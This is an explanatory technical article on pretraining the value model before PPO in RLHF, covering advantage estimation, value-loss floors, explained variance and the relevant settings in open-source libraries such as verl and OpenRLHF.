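# Pretraining the value model before PPO in RLHF

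## What does the value model do in RLHF, and what is pretraining it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Human labellers compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which in the best-known versions is proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. For each token (a word or a fragment of one) in a response, PPO needs an estimate of whether choosing that token made the outcome better or worse than expected. Another network, the value model, provides the expectation by predicting the reward still to come from an unfinished response. Value pretraining means fitting this network before PPO begins to change the language model.

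Two OpenAI papers established the usual RLHF method. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general instructions to produce the InstructGPT models. They outline three steps: supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, training the reward model, and PPO. The outline has no separate step for fitting the value model.

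### The four models

PPO-based RLHF uses four models. The policy, or actor, is the language model being trained, and it generates the response one token at a time. The reference model is normally a copy of the policy from before PPO, and is used to measure how far the policy has drifted. The reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a single score. The value model, or critic, takes the prompt and the response so far, and outputs a prediction at every token.

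PPO normally updates only the policy and the value model, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, which covers an open-source implementation, lists the four models as separate inputs. If the user doesn't supply a reference model, the trainer makes one by copying the policy.

How the reward model learns matters for what follows. Labellers see complete responses to the same prompt and mark which is better, and training minimises

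−log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) ),

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Since only differences count, the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, a verifier (a rule-based checker that marks the final answer right or wrong) can take the reward model's place. Both OpenAI papers used learned reward models.

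### A response as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) apply this scheme to dialogue in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a report from Fudan University and ByteDance. The state s_t is all the text so far, the action a_t is the next token, and the new state is the same text with that token added. Within a single response, the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling of tokens.

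The reward model scores only the whole response, so its score arrives at the last token. A smaller term arrives at every token: a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reward at token t is

r_t = −β log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ), plus the reward model's score if t is the last token.

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the token, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A token reduces the reward slightly if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and increases the reward slightly if the policy gives it a lower one. On average, drifting from the reference model reduces the reward. Stiennon and colleagues, who set β to 0.05 in their main runs, say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing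 onto one kind of output and keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was trained.

Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a "bandit", a problem with one action and one reward. RLHF can also be described token by token, and Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that both views are in use. The bandit view describes the process as a whole, in which the model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets one score. The token-level view applies inside PPO, because the penalty falls on each token and the value model makes a prediction at each one.

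The return is the sum of rewards from a given token to the end:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. According to Lambert, virtually all RLHF implementations set γ to 1, because the score belongs to the response as a whole and there is no principled reason to shrink it for the early tokens. At the start of PPO, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every penalty is zero and the return from each token is the final score.

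The value of a state is the expected return from there on:

V(s_t) = E[ G_t | s_t ],

the average over all the ways in which the current policy might finish the response. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as on the text. The same half-written proof has a high value under a policy that usually completes it correctly and a low one under a policy that usually makes a mistake in the next line.

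The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it, written Q(s_t, a_t), minus the value of the state before it:

A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t).

A positive advantage means the token was better than the policy's average choice at that point. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative ones. It could use raw returns instead of advantages, but returns vary a lot between sampled responses. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, and a good baseline makes the updates much less noisy.

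### From predictions to policy updates

Nobody knows the true values, so PPO works with the value model's predictions. The basic quantity is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The TD error is the reward just collected plus the change in the value model's prediction from one token to the next. If the model predicts 0.5 before a token and 0.8 after it, with no reward in between, the TD error is 0.3. The TD error would equal the advantage if the values were perfect, but with learned values its accuracy depends on the accuracy of both predictions.

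One can avoid leaning on the later prediction by waiting for the end of the response and subtracting V(s_t) from the return actually observed. That estimate rests on a real outcome, but it also credits or blames a token for all the luck that came after it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two approaches:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. When λ = 0, only the first TD error remains. When λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving G_t − V(s_t), the observed return minus the prediction. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95, which is still a common default.

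An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A response has three tokens and a final score of 1, with no KL penalty. The value model predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 before the first, second and third tokens.

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage at λ = 0 (the TD error) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
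| 3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At λ = 0, the second token has a negative advantage because the prediction fell after it, so PPO would make it less likely. At λ = 1, it has a positive advantage because the response ended better than the value model had predicted, so PPO would make it more likely. Over three tokens, λ = 0.95 gives almost the same advantages as λ = 1, but the results differ more over longer stretches. In a summary of 48 tokens, about the longest that Stiennon and colleagues aimed for, the final score has a weight of only about 0.09 (0.95 to the power of 47) in the first token's advantage, and the value model's predictions supply most of the rest.

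PPO then turns advantages into a change of the policy by maximising a clipped objective, averaged over tokens:

min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ), with ρ_t = π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t).

The ratio ρ_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, which is a recent snapshot and not the reference model. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. With that value, if a token has a positive advantage and its old probability was 0.10, the objective rewards raising the probability to 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat once the probability falls to 0.08. If the policy has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the full correction still applies. Clipping restrains the size of a step but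 does not correct an advantage that has the wrong sign.

The value model learns alongside, by minimising the value loss, the mean squared difference between predictions and targets:

L_V = average of ( V(s_t) − target_t )².

The simplest target is the observed return, called a Monte Carlo target. Many implementations instead add the GAE advantage to the value model's earlier prediction. When λ is below 1, this target is bootstrapped, meaning that it depends partly on the value model's own predictions at later tokens.

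In the algorithm Zheng and colleagues describe, each round begins with the policy generating a batch of responses. The value model then makes the predictions used to compute the advantages, the policy updates, and only then does the value model train on the new returns. The first policy update therefore depends on predictions the value model made before it had trained on any returns.

### Where the value model's weights come from

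Those first predictions depend on the value model's starting weights, which usually come from one of two sources. One is the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both copied its parameters into the value model. This is convenient because a reward model is already a language model with an output layer that yields one number. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value model completely separate from the policy, because in a shared network the value updates could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. Their policy, reward model and value model were all the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even though their largest policy had 175 billion parameters. This saved computation, and they had also found that training reward models at the larger size could be unstable, which made those models less suitable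 as value models.

The other source is the supervised model, which was fine-tuned on demonstrations. Its last layer produces probabilities for the next token, so the trainers replace it with a value head, a small new layer with random weights that turns the network's internal state into one number. Zheng and colleagues tried both this and copying the reward model.

With a random head, the value model's first predictions have nothing to do with reward. A copied reward model may well hold useful information about what makes a response good, but it was trained only to compare finished responses, and nearly every state a value model has to assess is an unfinished one. The training loss did not constrain its scores for those states, which is why Zheng and colleagues call it a "less-than-perfect choice". Lambert describes a related problem in ordinary RLHF runs. When a length limit cuts responses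 short, they fall outside what the reward model saw in training, and its scores become unpredictable.

A reward model should give a low score to the partial summary "My sister wants to move in with me, but", because it is poor as a finished summary. Its value as a state may still be high if the policy nearly always completes such a sentence well. A value always depends on a particular policy, whereas the reward model's task involves no policy. Rewards and values can also differ in scale. Zheng and colleagues normalise and clip the reward scores before PPO uses them, so the returns in their set-up are no longer on the scale of the reward model's raw output.

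Value pretraining addresses these mismatches before they can affect the policy. Trainers freeze the policy, sample responses from it, score them with the frozen reward model, and train the value model to minimise the value loss on the resulting returns. They begin updating the policy only after this step, which is also called critic pretraining or critic warm-up. Without it, PPO starts with a cold critic, a value model not yet fitted to the policy being trained, whose errors can push the early updates in the wrong direction.

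Zheng and colleagues include value pretraining in PPO-max, their recommended recipe. They copy the reward model into the value model and pretrain the copy before starting PPO. They propose this pretraining as a general replacement for learning-rate warm-up, the common practice of starting with very small updates and gradually enlarging them. The full sequence is supervised fine-tuning, reward model training, value pretraining and PPO. The value model keeps learning during PPO because every policy update changes the values it has to predict.

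## How is the value model fitted while the policy and reward model stay fixed?

Fitting the value model is a supervised learning problem that uses data generated by the policy. The code is close to that of a PPO run with the policy update switched off.

### The fitting loop

One pass of the loop runs as follows:

1. The frozen policy samples responses to a batch of prompts. The sampling temperature and length limit should match those planned for PPO, since the chance of a good ending depends on how the sampler draws tokens as well as on the policy's weights.
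2. The frozen reward model, or a verifier, scores each finished response.
3. The trainer computes a target for every token position. With Monte Carlo targets and no discounting, the target is the final score minus any KL penalties on the remaining tokens.
4. The value model reads the prompt and the response so far, and makes a prediction at each position before it sees the next token.
5. An optimiser changes the value model's weights to reduce the mean squared difference between predictions and targets. No gradient reaches the policy.

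The loop repeats, usually with fresh responses, until the value loss stops falling. The trainer then saves the value model and loads it as the starting critic for PPO.

A 500-token response that scores 1 supplies 500 pairs of prefix and target, and without a KL penalty all 500 targets equal 1. These pairs are far from independent, because their targets all come from the same score. To learn that a certain kind of prefix is worth 0.7, the value model needs many similar prefixes from different responses, some with high scores and some with low ones.

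*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes one such procedure. The ByteDance researchers were training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve competition mathematics with a long chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), begins by pretraining the value model. They sample continuously from a fixed policy, such as the supervised model, and update the value model with λ = 1 until the value loss and explained variance settle. They then save a checkpoint and load it for later experiments.

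Unlike ordinary RLHF, their setting uses a verifier that ignores the reasoning and scores only the final answer, giving 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The KL coefficient is also 0, so every token in a response has that score as its target. A perfect value model would output 2p − 1 at each token, where p is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer from that token.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for:

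EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G).

Explained variance is 0 for a constant prediction and 1 for a perfect one. Yuan and colleagues write that both value loss and explained variance should reach low values, which looks like a mistake, since explained variance rises as the fit improves. Both are worth tracking because they detect different errors. If every prediction is too high by 3, explained variance is unaffected because Var(G − V) stays the same, but the value loss will be large.

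In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the fast stage as "range alignment", in which the predictions move to the scale of the returns, and the slow stage as "knowledge injection", in which the value model learns which tokens make success more likely. The loss curve alone cannot confirm this interpretation. Explained variance would be a better test, because it should rise clearly above zero only once the second stage begins.

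### Why the target stands still

PPO never updates the reward model, so the change that matters here is freezing the policy. Written as a sum over all possible continuations y, the value of a prefix s is

V(s) = Σ_y π(y | s) · G(s, y).

If the policy and the scorer are both fixed, V(s), the expected return from prefix s, is also fixed. Regression on sampled returns finds this value even though no training example contains it. For a single prediction v and a sampled return G, the derivative of the expected squared error E[(v − G)²] is 2(v − E[G]), which is zero only when v equals the expected return. The lowest possible loss is still above zero because individual returns vary.

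During PPO, by contrast, π(y | s) changes with every policy update, so the value model's target moves while it learns.

The KL penalty is normally zero at this stage, as it is at the start of PPO, because the policy and the reference model are identical. They may differ if, for example, a new value model is being fitted to a policy that has already been through some PPO. The penalties are then nonzero and the target varies from token to token, but the expected return from each prefix is still fixed because both models are frozen.

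Reward normalisation can still cause some shift in the value model's targets if it uses a running record of past means and variances, as in the recipe of Zheng and colleagues. The *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF, a widely used open-source library, lists a similar option. Early on, the same response can receive different rewards in different batches, but these statistics soon settle because the policy is frozen. It makes sense to carry them over into PPO with the value checkpoint, because starting them afresh would shift the scale of the returns again.

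### A two-token example

Suppose that a policy begins its response with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (probability 0.4). After A, the second and last token leads to a score of 2 or 0 with equal chance. After B, the score is always −1. With no KL penalty, the true values are:

V(after A) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

V(after B) = −1

V(prompt) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

In a batch of ten responses that matches these probabilities exactly, six begin with A, of which three score 2 and three score 0, and four begin with B and score −1. At the prompt, the value model receives the same input ten times, with the targets 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1 and −1. No single prediction matches all of them, and the squared error is smallest at their mean, 0.2. After A, the best prediction is 1, although no response receives that score. After B, the value model can predict the score exactly because it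 is always −1.

The table below shows how the fit progresses when all predictions start at 0 and each round moves every prediction halfway to the mean of its targets. The last column uses bootstrapped targets with λ = 0, so the target at the prompt is the value model's prediction after the first token.

| Round | After A | After B | Prompt, observed returns | Prompt, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
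| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.750 | −0.750 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.175 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.938 | −0.938 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the fitted values, the advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for A and −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 for B, so PPO makes A more likely. If its updates raise the probability of A to 0.9, the true value at the prompt becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the fitted value of 0.2 is now too low. The values after A and after B stay correct because the policy's behaviour from those points on has not changed.

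### Observed returns or bootstrapped targets

The last column of the table lags because the predictions after A and after B are both 0 in the first round, so the target at the prompt is 0 regardless of the responses' scores. The scores affect the target at the prompt only after the predictions at later tokens have started to change. At λ = 0, this effect moves back one token per round.

A λ of 0.95 is less extreme, but the final score's weight in the target still shrinks with distance, as it does in the advantage. The weight is about 0.006 for a token 100 steps before the last one and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000 steps. At the context lengths Yuan and colleagues used, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of the value model's own later predictions.

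With a frozen policy, bootstrapping can in principle reach the same values, as it does in the table, but its targets change whenever the value model does. The optimiser treats each target as a constant, although the target depends on the same weights as the prediction. This is a semi-gradient method, and Yuan and colleagues point out that such methods tend to be unstable. At λ = 1, the value model instead regresses on recorded returns.

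Using observed returns as targets adds noise. The default λ of 0.95 came from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way and total returns vary a lot. Yuan and colleagues argue that reducing variance matters less for the value model when the only reward is one score at the end. In their setting, with scores of 1 and −1, the variance of the return cannot exceed 1. They also keep λ = 1 for the value model's targets throughout PPO, and use 0.95 only for the policy's advantages.

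Monte Carlo targets also don't depend on the value model, so a trainer can compute them once and reuse them for several passes or several value models.

### A separate stage or critic-only steps

In *VASPO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted the value model in a fully separate stage, again with a verifier. They sampled eight responses to each training prompt from the initial policy, labelled each response right or wrong, and trained the value model on the stored set for two epochs. Their mathematics dataset has 103,022 problems, giving about 824,000 responses before any rebalancing. The value model began as a copy of the policy's network with a new value head. They also used the same responses and labels to train versions of the value model that were given the reference answer or a worked solution. On mathematics, the loss fell overall and explained variance rose for all versions, and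 the versions with extra information ended with the better fit.

Wu and colleagues also repeated incorrect responses until they were about as common as correct ones. This balancing changes what the regression converges to, so if the policy is usually right, the value model will underestimate its chance of answering correctly.

VC-PPO also pretrains the value model in a separate stage before PPO, but it generates new responses during that stage. Yuan and colleagues saved the value model at several points in pretraining to start PPO from each checkpoint and compare the results.

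The alternative is to run everything in one job. PPO generates responses, scores them and trains the value model as usual, but skips the policy update for the first N steps. Two common open-source libraries support this. In OpenRLHF, `--critic.freezing_steps` keeps the actor frozen for the first N updates while the critic trains. In verl, which both Yuan's and Wu's groups used, the setting is `trainer.critic_warmup`. nano-verl's *Config Explanation*, a copy of verl's configuration page, defines it as the number of iterations that train the critic before policy learning begins. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a list of training parameters updated in July 2026, gives its value as 0 by default, which means no critic warm-up.

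| | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Critic-only steps | `trainer.critic_warmup`, default 0 | `--critic.freezing_steps` |
| GAE λ | `algorithm.lam`, default 1.0 | `--algo.advantage.lambd`, default 1.0 |
| Value clipping | `critic.cliprange_value`, default 0.5 | `--critic.value_clip`, default 0.5 |
| Saving the value model | `trainer.save_freq`, default −1 (no saving) | `--critic.save_value_network` |

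Since λ defaults to 1 in both libraries, critic-only steps use Monte Carlo targets unless the user changes it. Each library has only one λ setting, so lowering it to 0.95 for the policy's advantages should also produce bootstrapped targets during the warm-up. A separate pretraining run can use its own λ.

Critic-only steps also use PPO's value clipping, which limits how far the loss can push a prediction within one batch. In the common form, which Wu and colleagues write out, the loss is the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the new prediction clipped to within a fixed distance of the old one. With a clip range of 0.5, the loss becomes flat once a prediction has moved 0.5 towards a distant target, so the prediction gets no further gradient until the next batch. A value model that starts at 0 when the returns are all near 5 would need about ten batches to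 reach the right scale. Wu and colleagues used a plain squared error, without this limit, for their offline stage.

Skipping the policy update can crash the training run. lwzhenglittle (2026) explains in *wake up rollout replicas when actor update is skipped by critic warmup*, a proposed fix to verl's code, that the trainer skips the update while `critic_warmup` is greater than the step counter. If the counter starts at 1, a setting of 20 gives 19 critic-only steps. The normal update also reactivates the text-generation engine, which can go idle after each batch to free memory. During warm-up the engine was not reactivated, and the run crashed after its first step. lwzhenglittle tested the fix only on Ascend chips because they had no Nvidia hardware.

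The main difference in computation is how often responses have to be generated. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with a 4-billion-parameter policy, generation was the slowest part of training, at about 192 seconds per step. Critic-only steps require new responses in every run, whereas any number of runs can share a saved value model. Those runs must start from the same policy and use the same scorer, because the saved model's estimates hold only for that pair.

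During PPO itself, Wu and colleagues also train the value model on each batch's returns before they compute the advantages, so its predictions are up to date with the policy that generated the responses. The algorithm of Zheng and colleagues updates the policy first. The drawback of fitting the value model first is that it has already been trained on the returns of the responses it evaluates. If it memorised those returns, at λ = 1 every prediction would equal the return, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Wu and colleagues run only one round of value training per batch.

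### When the value head shares the policy's network

All of this assumes that the value model has its own network. OpenRLHF treats the policy and value model as separate models and can place them on different GPUs, and verl gives the value model its own model path and optimiser. Other PPO implementations save memory by attaching the value head to the policy's network, so that one forward pass produces both the next-token probabilities and a value.

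With a shared network, freezing the policy freezes most of the value model too. Any change to the shared layers would alter the next-token probabilities, so only the head can train. If the head is a single linear layer, the prediction is

V(s) = w · h(s) + b,

where h(s) is the network's internal state after reading the prefix, w is a list of trainable weights and b is a trainable constant. The fit becomes a linear regression on features that the network learned for producing text.

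A linear head can fail when the value depends on how features combine. Suppose the internal state has only two features, which record whether a calculation has a sign error in its first line and in its second line. Two sign errors cancel out, so the answer will be right (value 1) after no errors or two, and wrong (value 0) after one. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear head predicts 0.5 for all of them. A separate value model could fit all four cases by adjusting its lower layers to detect an odd number of errors.

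The constant b can bring the predictions to the right average level. Beyond that, the head can learn only distinctions that a linear layer can compute from the frozen features. Real internal states have thousands of features, and some may already contain the information the head needs, so this limit will be tighter on some tasks than on others. A deeper head would help, as would an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights inside the network that is active only when computing values. The adapter requires a second pass through the network.

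Sharing layers between the policy and value model also causes a problem once PPO begins training those layers. Each policy update changes h(s), so a value head fitted to the old features can become wrong even for prefixes whose true value has stayed the same.

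## What would it mean for the value loss to go to zero?

Zheng and colleagues list ways to prepare the value model before PPO. One has a stopping point that training cannot normally reach: "Optimize only the reward model until the loss of value prediction function approaches zero."

The natural reading of the sentence is that "reward model" means the copy that becomes the value model, and "only" means the policy stays frozen. The original reward model stays unchanged and continues to score responses. The sentence comes from a passage on initialising the critic, and the paper's final recipe starts the critic from the reward model and pretrains it before PPO. Read literally, the sentence describes training the reward model that scores responses, which is unlikely to be the intended meaning. If that model could change, the easiest way to reduce the loss would be to give every response the same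 score, which would erase the preferences it had learned.

The value loss can't approach zero when responses that share a prefix end with different returns. The loss compares each prediction with the return of an individual response, and the value model's single prediction for the shared prefix can't match all of those returns.

### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Take a prefix s with true value V(s), and suppose that the value model predicts v. The gap between a sampled return G and the prediction has two parts: G − V(s), which is the luck of that sample, and V(s) − v, which is the model's error. Squaring the gap and averaging over all the ways the policy might continue from s gives

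E[ (G − v)² | s ] = (V(s) − v)² + Var(G | s).

The cross term, 2(V(s) − v) · E[G − V(s) | s], vanishes because V(s) is the mean of G. Training can bring the squared error (V(s) − v)² to zero. The variance Var(G | s) depends only on the policy and the scorer, so it is the lowest expected loss that a value model reading only the prefix can reach. This minimum is zero only if every continuation from s has the same return.

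Suppose a verifier gives 1 or −1 and the policy succeeds from s with probability p. The expected return is 2p − 1 and the expected squared return is 1, so the floor, which is the variance of the return, is 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p). With scores of 1 and 0, it is p(1 − p), a quarter as large.

| Chance of success | Best prediction (scores ±1) | Loss floor (scores ±1) | Loss floor (scores 0 and 1) |
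|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A perfect value model therefore has a loss of 1 on prompts that the policy solves half the time. Trainers often prefer such prompts. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models with a verifier and a value model. They accept a prompt with a probability that rises with 4p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's estimated success rate. This rule favours prompts of middling difficulty, which have the highest loss floor. A value model could have a higher loss on such a set than another model with the same architecture has on easy problems, and still be the better predictor. Their pretraining losses, on scores of 1 and −1, levelled off at 0.20 to 0.24.

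The loss of a perfect value model also depends on how the loss is defined. Yuan and colleagues multiply the squared error by ½, as do Shen and colleagues in their loss for updating the value model during reinforcement learning. With that factor, a perfect value model has a loss of 0.5 instead of 1 at p = 0.5.

A learned reward model gives a range of scores, so the minimum loss has no such formula, but the loss decomposes in the same way. If the scores of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.6, the lowest possible loss at the first token is their variance, 0.36, however long the value model trains.

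The two-token example from the previous section shows the lowest loss a value model can expect over a whole batch. At the prompt, the return is 2, 0 or −1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so its variance is 1.56. The variance is 1 after token A and 0 after token B, so the average variance at the second position is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Averaged over both positions, a perfect value model has a loss of (1.56 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.08.

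Explained variance has a matching ceiling. The returns have a variance of 1.56, so the perfect model's explained variance is 1 − 1.08 / 1.56, or about 0.31, and more training can't bring it close to 1. At the prompt, even the perfect model's explained variance is 0, because every response in this example starts from the same prompt and the model can only predict a constant there.

### The floor along a response

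A longer prefix leaves less to chance. The law of total variance puts this exactly:

Var(G | s_t) = E[ Var(G | s_{t+1}) | s_t ] + Var( V(s_{t+1}) | s_t ).

The variance before a token equals the average variance remaining after it, plus the variance in value that the choice of token creates. In the two-token example, 1.56 = 0.60 + 0.96, where the 0.96 comes from the choice between A and B. Variance cannot be negative, so on average the floor never rises from one token to the next.

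The floor can still rise within a single response. If a policy with a 0.9 chance of solving a problem makes a mistake that cuts the chance to 0.5, the floor jumps from 0.36 to 1. Such jumps must be rare or small enough that the average over possible next tokens satisfies the equation.

In ordinary RLHF, the last token is usually an end marker. By then the value model has read all the text that determines the reward model's score, so the floor on its loss is close to zero. On a mathematics task with a verifier, the floor drops once the policy has written its final answer. The loss can approach zero at these positions, and a plot of the loss by position would show this. A single average over all tokens also includes early positions, where the outcome is still uncertain.

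Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) state in *LE CRITIQUE* that giving an ideal predictor more information never increases its expected squared error. They apply this rule to value models that see information hidden from the policy, such as the answer to a reasoning problem. However, the extra information doesn't always reduce the lowest achievable error. Wu and colleagues observe that if the prompt already determines a reference solution, showing the solution adds no information in principle, so it can help only by making the prediction easier for a network of limited ability.

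This gives an indirect test of whether a trained value model has reached its floor. Wu and colleagues pretrained ordinary and solution-reading value models on the same stored responses, and the ordinary ones finished with the higher loss. Since the floor was the same for both, the ordinary models had probably stopped above it, unless the solution-reading ones had just memorised more. Venkatraman and colleagues saw the largest gain in explained variance on Sudoku, where the privileged value model was given the completed grid. An ordinary value model must work out much of the puzzle to predict whether a partly filled grid can still be completed. This comparison is looser than Wu and colleagues', because each value model was evaluated on a different policy, trained with that model's own advantages. Both results come from tasks with checkable answers, and they suggest that a loss curve can flatten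 before the loss reaches its floor.

### How a reported loss can come close to zero anyway

Sometimes a low loss is genuine because the outcomes are nearly certain. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, a value model that tells them apart has a loss of about 0.04 on scores of ±1. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. At temperature zero the policy generates the same response to a prompt every time, so a value model could in principle predict every return exactly. That would be weak evidence of its accuracy at the higher temperature used for PPO, where the policy samples other continuations.

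An uninformative value model can also have a low loss when most responses succeed or most fail. In a diagnostic test by Wu and colleagues, a frozen 4-billion-parameter policy produced 3,072 continuations of partly written mathematics solutions, and 2,517 of them were correct. Predicting 0.82 every time would have given a mean squared error of only 0.15 on scores of 0 and 1, but an explained variance of zero.

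A value model can memorise scores if it is trained several times on the same stored responses. Nearly every sampled response is unique after the first few dozen tokens, so a large network can memorise the score that goes with it. The loss on the stored responses can then fall below the floor, all the way to zero.

In the extreme case, on prompts with a success rate of 0.5, the value model outputs the recorded outcome, 1 or −1, for every stored response and has a loss of 0. If it also outputs 1 or −1 on new responses, but independently of the outcome, half of its predictions are right, with a squared error of 0, and half are wrong, with a squared error of 4. The average loss on new responses is then 2, twice the loss from always predicting 0, and the explained variance is −1.

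Testing the value model on fresh responses exposes this kind of failure. The test prompts should also be new, because a value model can memorize how often the policy solved a particular problem without memorizing any one response. During the first pass through a stored dataset, the trainer computes the loss on each batch before the model has trained on it, so a sudden drop in loss at the start of the second pass is a warning sign. There is little direct evidence on how often value pretraining fails this way. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting in their longest pretraining run, but they sampled new responses continuously and do not report a held-out loss that would confirm it.

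The value loss can also be small because the rewards are small. Dividing all rewards by 10 divides the squared error by 100 without improving the value model. Zheng and colleagues subtract the mean from the reward model's scores, divide by the standard deviation and clip the result to ±δ, where δ was 0.3 in one of their comparisons. If the normalised scores follow a bell curve, a value model that always predicts 0 has a loss of about 0.08 after clipping at 0.3, compared with 1 before clipping.

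Clipping may therefore partly explain why the value loss "approaches zero" in their description. This is only a possibility, because the passage on value pretraining does not give the δ they used and they generally recommend a relaxed clipping range. Explained variance is a useful check because rescaling the rewards and predictions together leaves it unchanged.

### Low loss on bootstrapped targets

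With bootstrapped targets, a value model can reach a tiny loss without predicting the outcome. Suppose every response has 1,000 tokens, the final score is 1 or −1 equally often, and the value model always predicts 0. At λ = 0, the target for each of the first 999 tokens is the prediction at the next token, which is also 0, so the error is zero. Only the last token has the score as its target, and its squared error is 1, so the average loss is 1/1,000 = 0.001. With Monte Carlo targets, every token has a squared error of 1, so the average loss is 1.

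The result is similar for the common setting λ = 0.95. The target k tokens before the last one is 0.95ᵏ times the final score, so the squared errors shrink quickly with distance from the end. They add up to about 10.3 over the whole response, which makes the average loss 0.010.

A perfect value model would do no better at λ = 0. Its predictions change as the response unfolds, and each change counts as an error in the previous prediction. By the law of total variance, the expected squares of these changes add up to the variance of the return at the prompt, which is 1 here, so its average loss is also 0.001. The same happens in the two-token example. A value model that always predicts 0.2 has a one-step loss of 0 at the prompt and 1.56 at the second token, while the perfect model has losses of 0.96 and 0.6. Both average 0.78, but the Monte Carlo loss is 1.56 for the constant model and 1.08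 for the perfect one.

Explained variance can mislead too if it is computed against bootstrapped targets. Suppose the predictions in the 1,000-token example rise steadily from 0 to 1 along every response, whatever its outcome. Each prediction is very close to the next, so at λ = 0 the explained variance is about 0.98. Measured against the observed returns, it is about −0.08, slightly worse than a constant prediction would score. Anyone using explained variance to decide when to stop pretraining therefore needs to compute it on observed returns, even if the training targets are bootstrapped.

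### What zero loss would do to the policy update

At λ = 1, the Monte Carlo value loss on a batch, without the factor of ½, is the average squared advantage. If this loss were zero on the batch used for a policy update, every advantage would be zero and the batch would give the policy no learning signal. A smaller λ wouldn't help because, with no KL penalty, the predictions would equal the final score at every token of a response, so every TD error would also be zero.

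A perfect value model still leaves a training signal because it predicts the average return from a prefix, not the return of each response. Suppose a policy has a 0.9 chance of success from some prefix, and responses score 1 for success and −1 for failure. The correct prediction is 0.8, so successful responses have an advantage of 0.2 at that point and failures have −1.8. These advantages average to zero (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0), but the policy can still learn from them because some next tokens lead to failure more often than others.

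The two-token example separates the useful part of this variation from the noise. The true value of the prompt is 0.2. Responses that begin with A have an advantage of 1.8 or −0.2 at the first token, averaging 0.8, and responses that begin with B have −1.2. The variance of the returns at the prompt is 1.56, of which 0.96 comes from the difference between A and B. The policy needs to learn this difference, and a value model could push the loss at the prompt below 0.96 only by erasing some of it.

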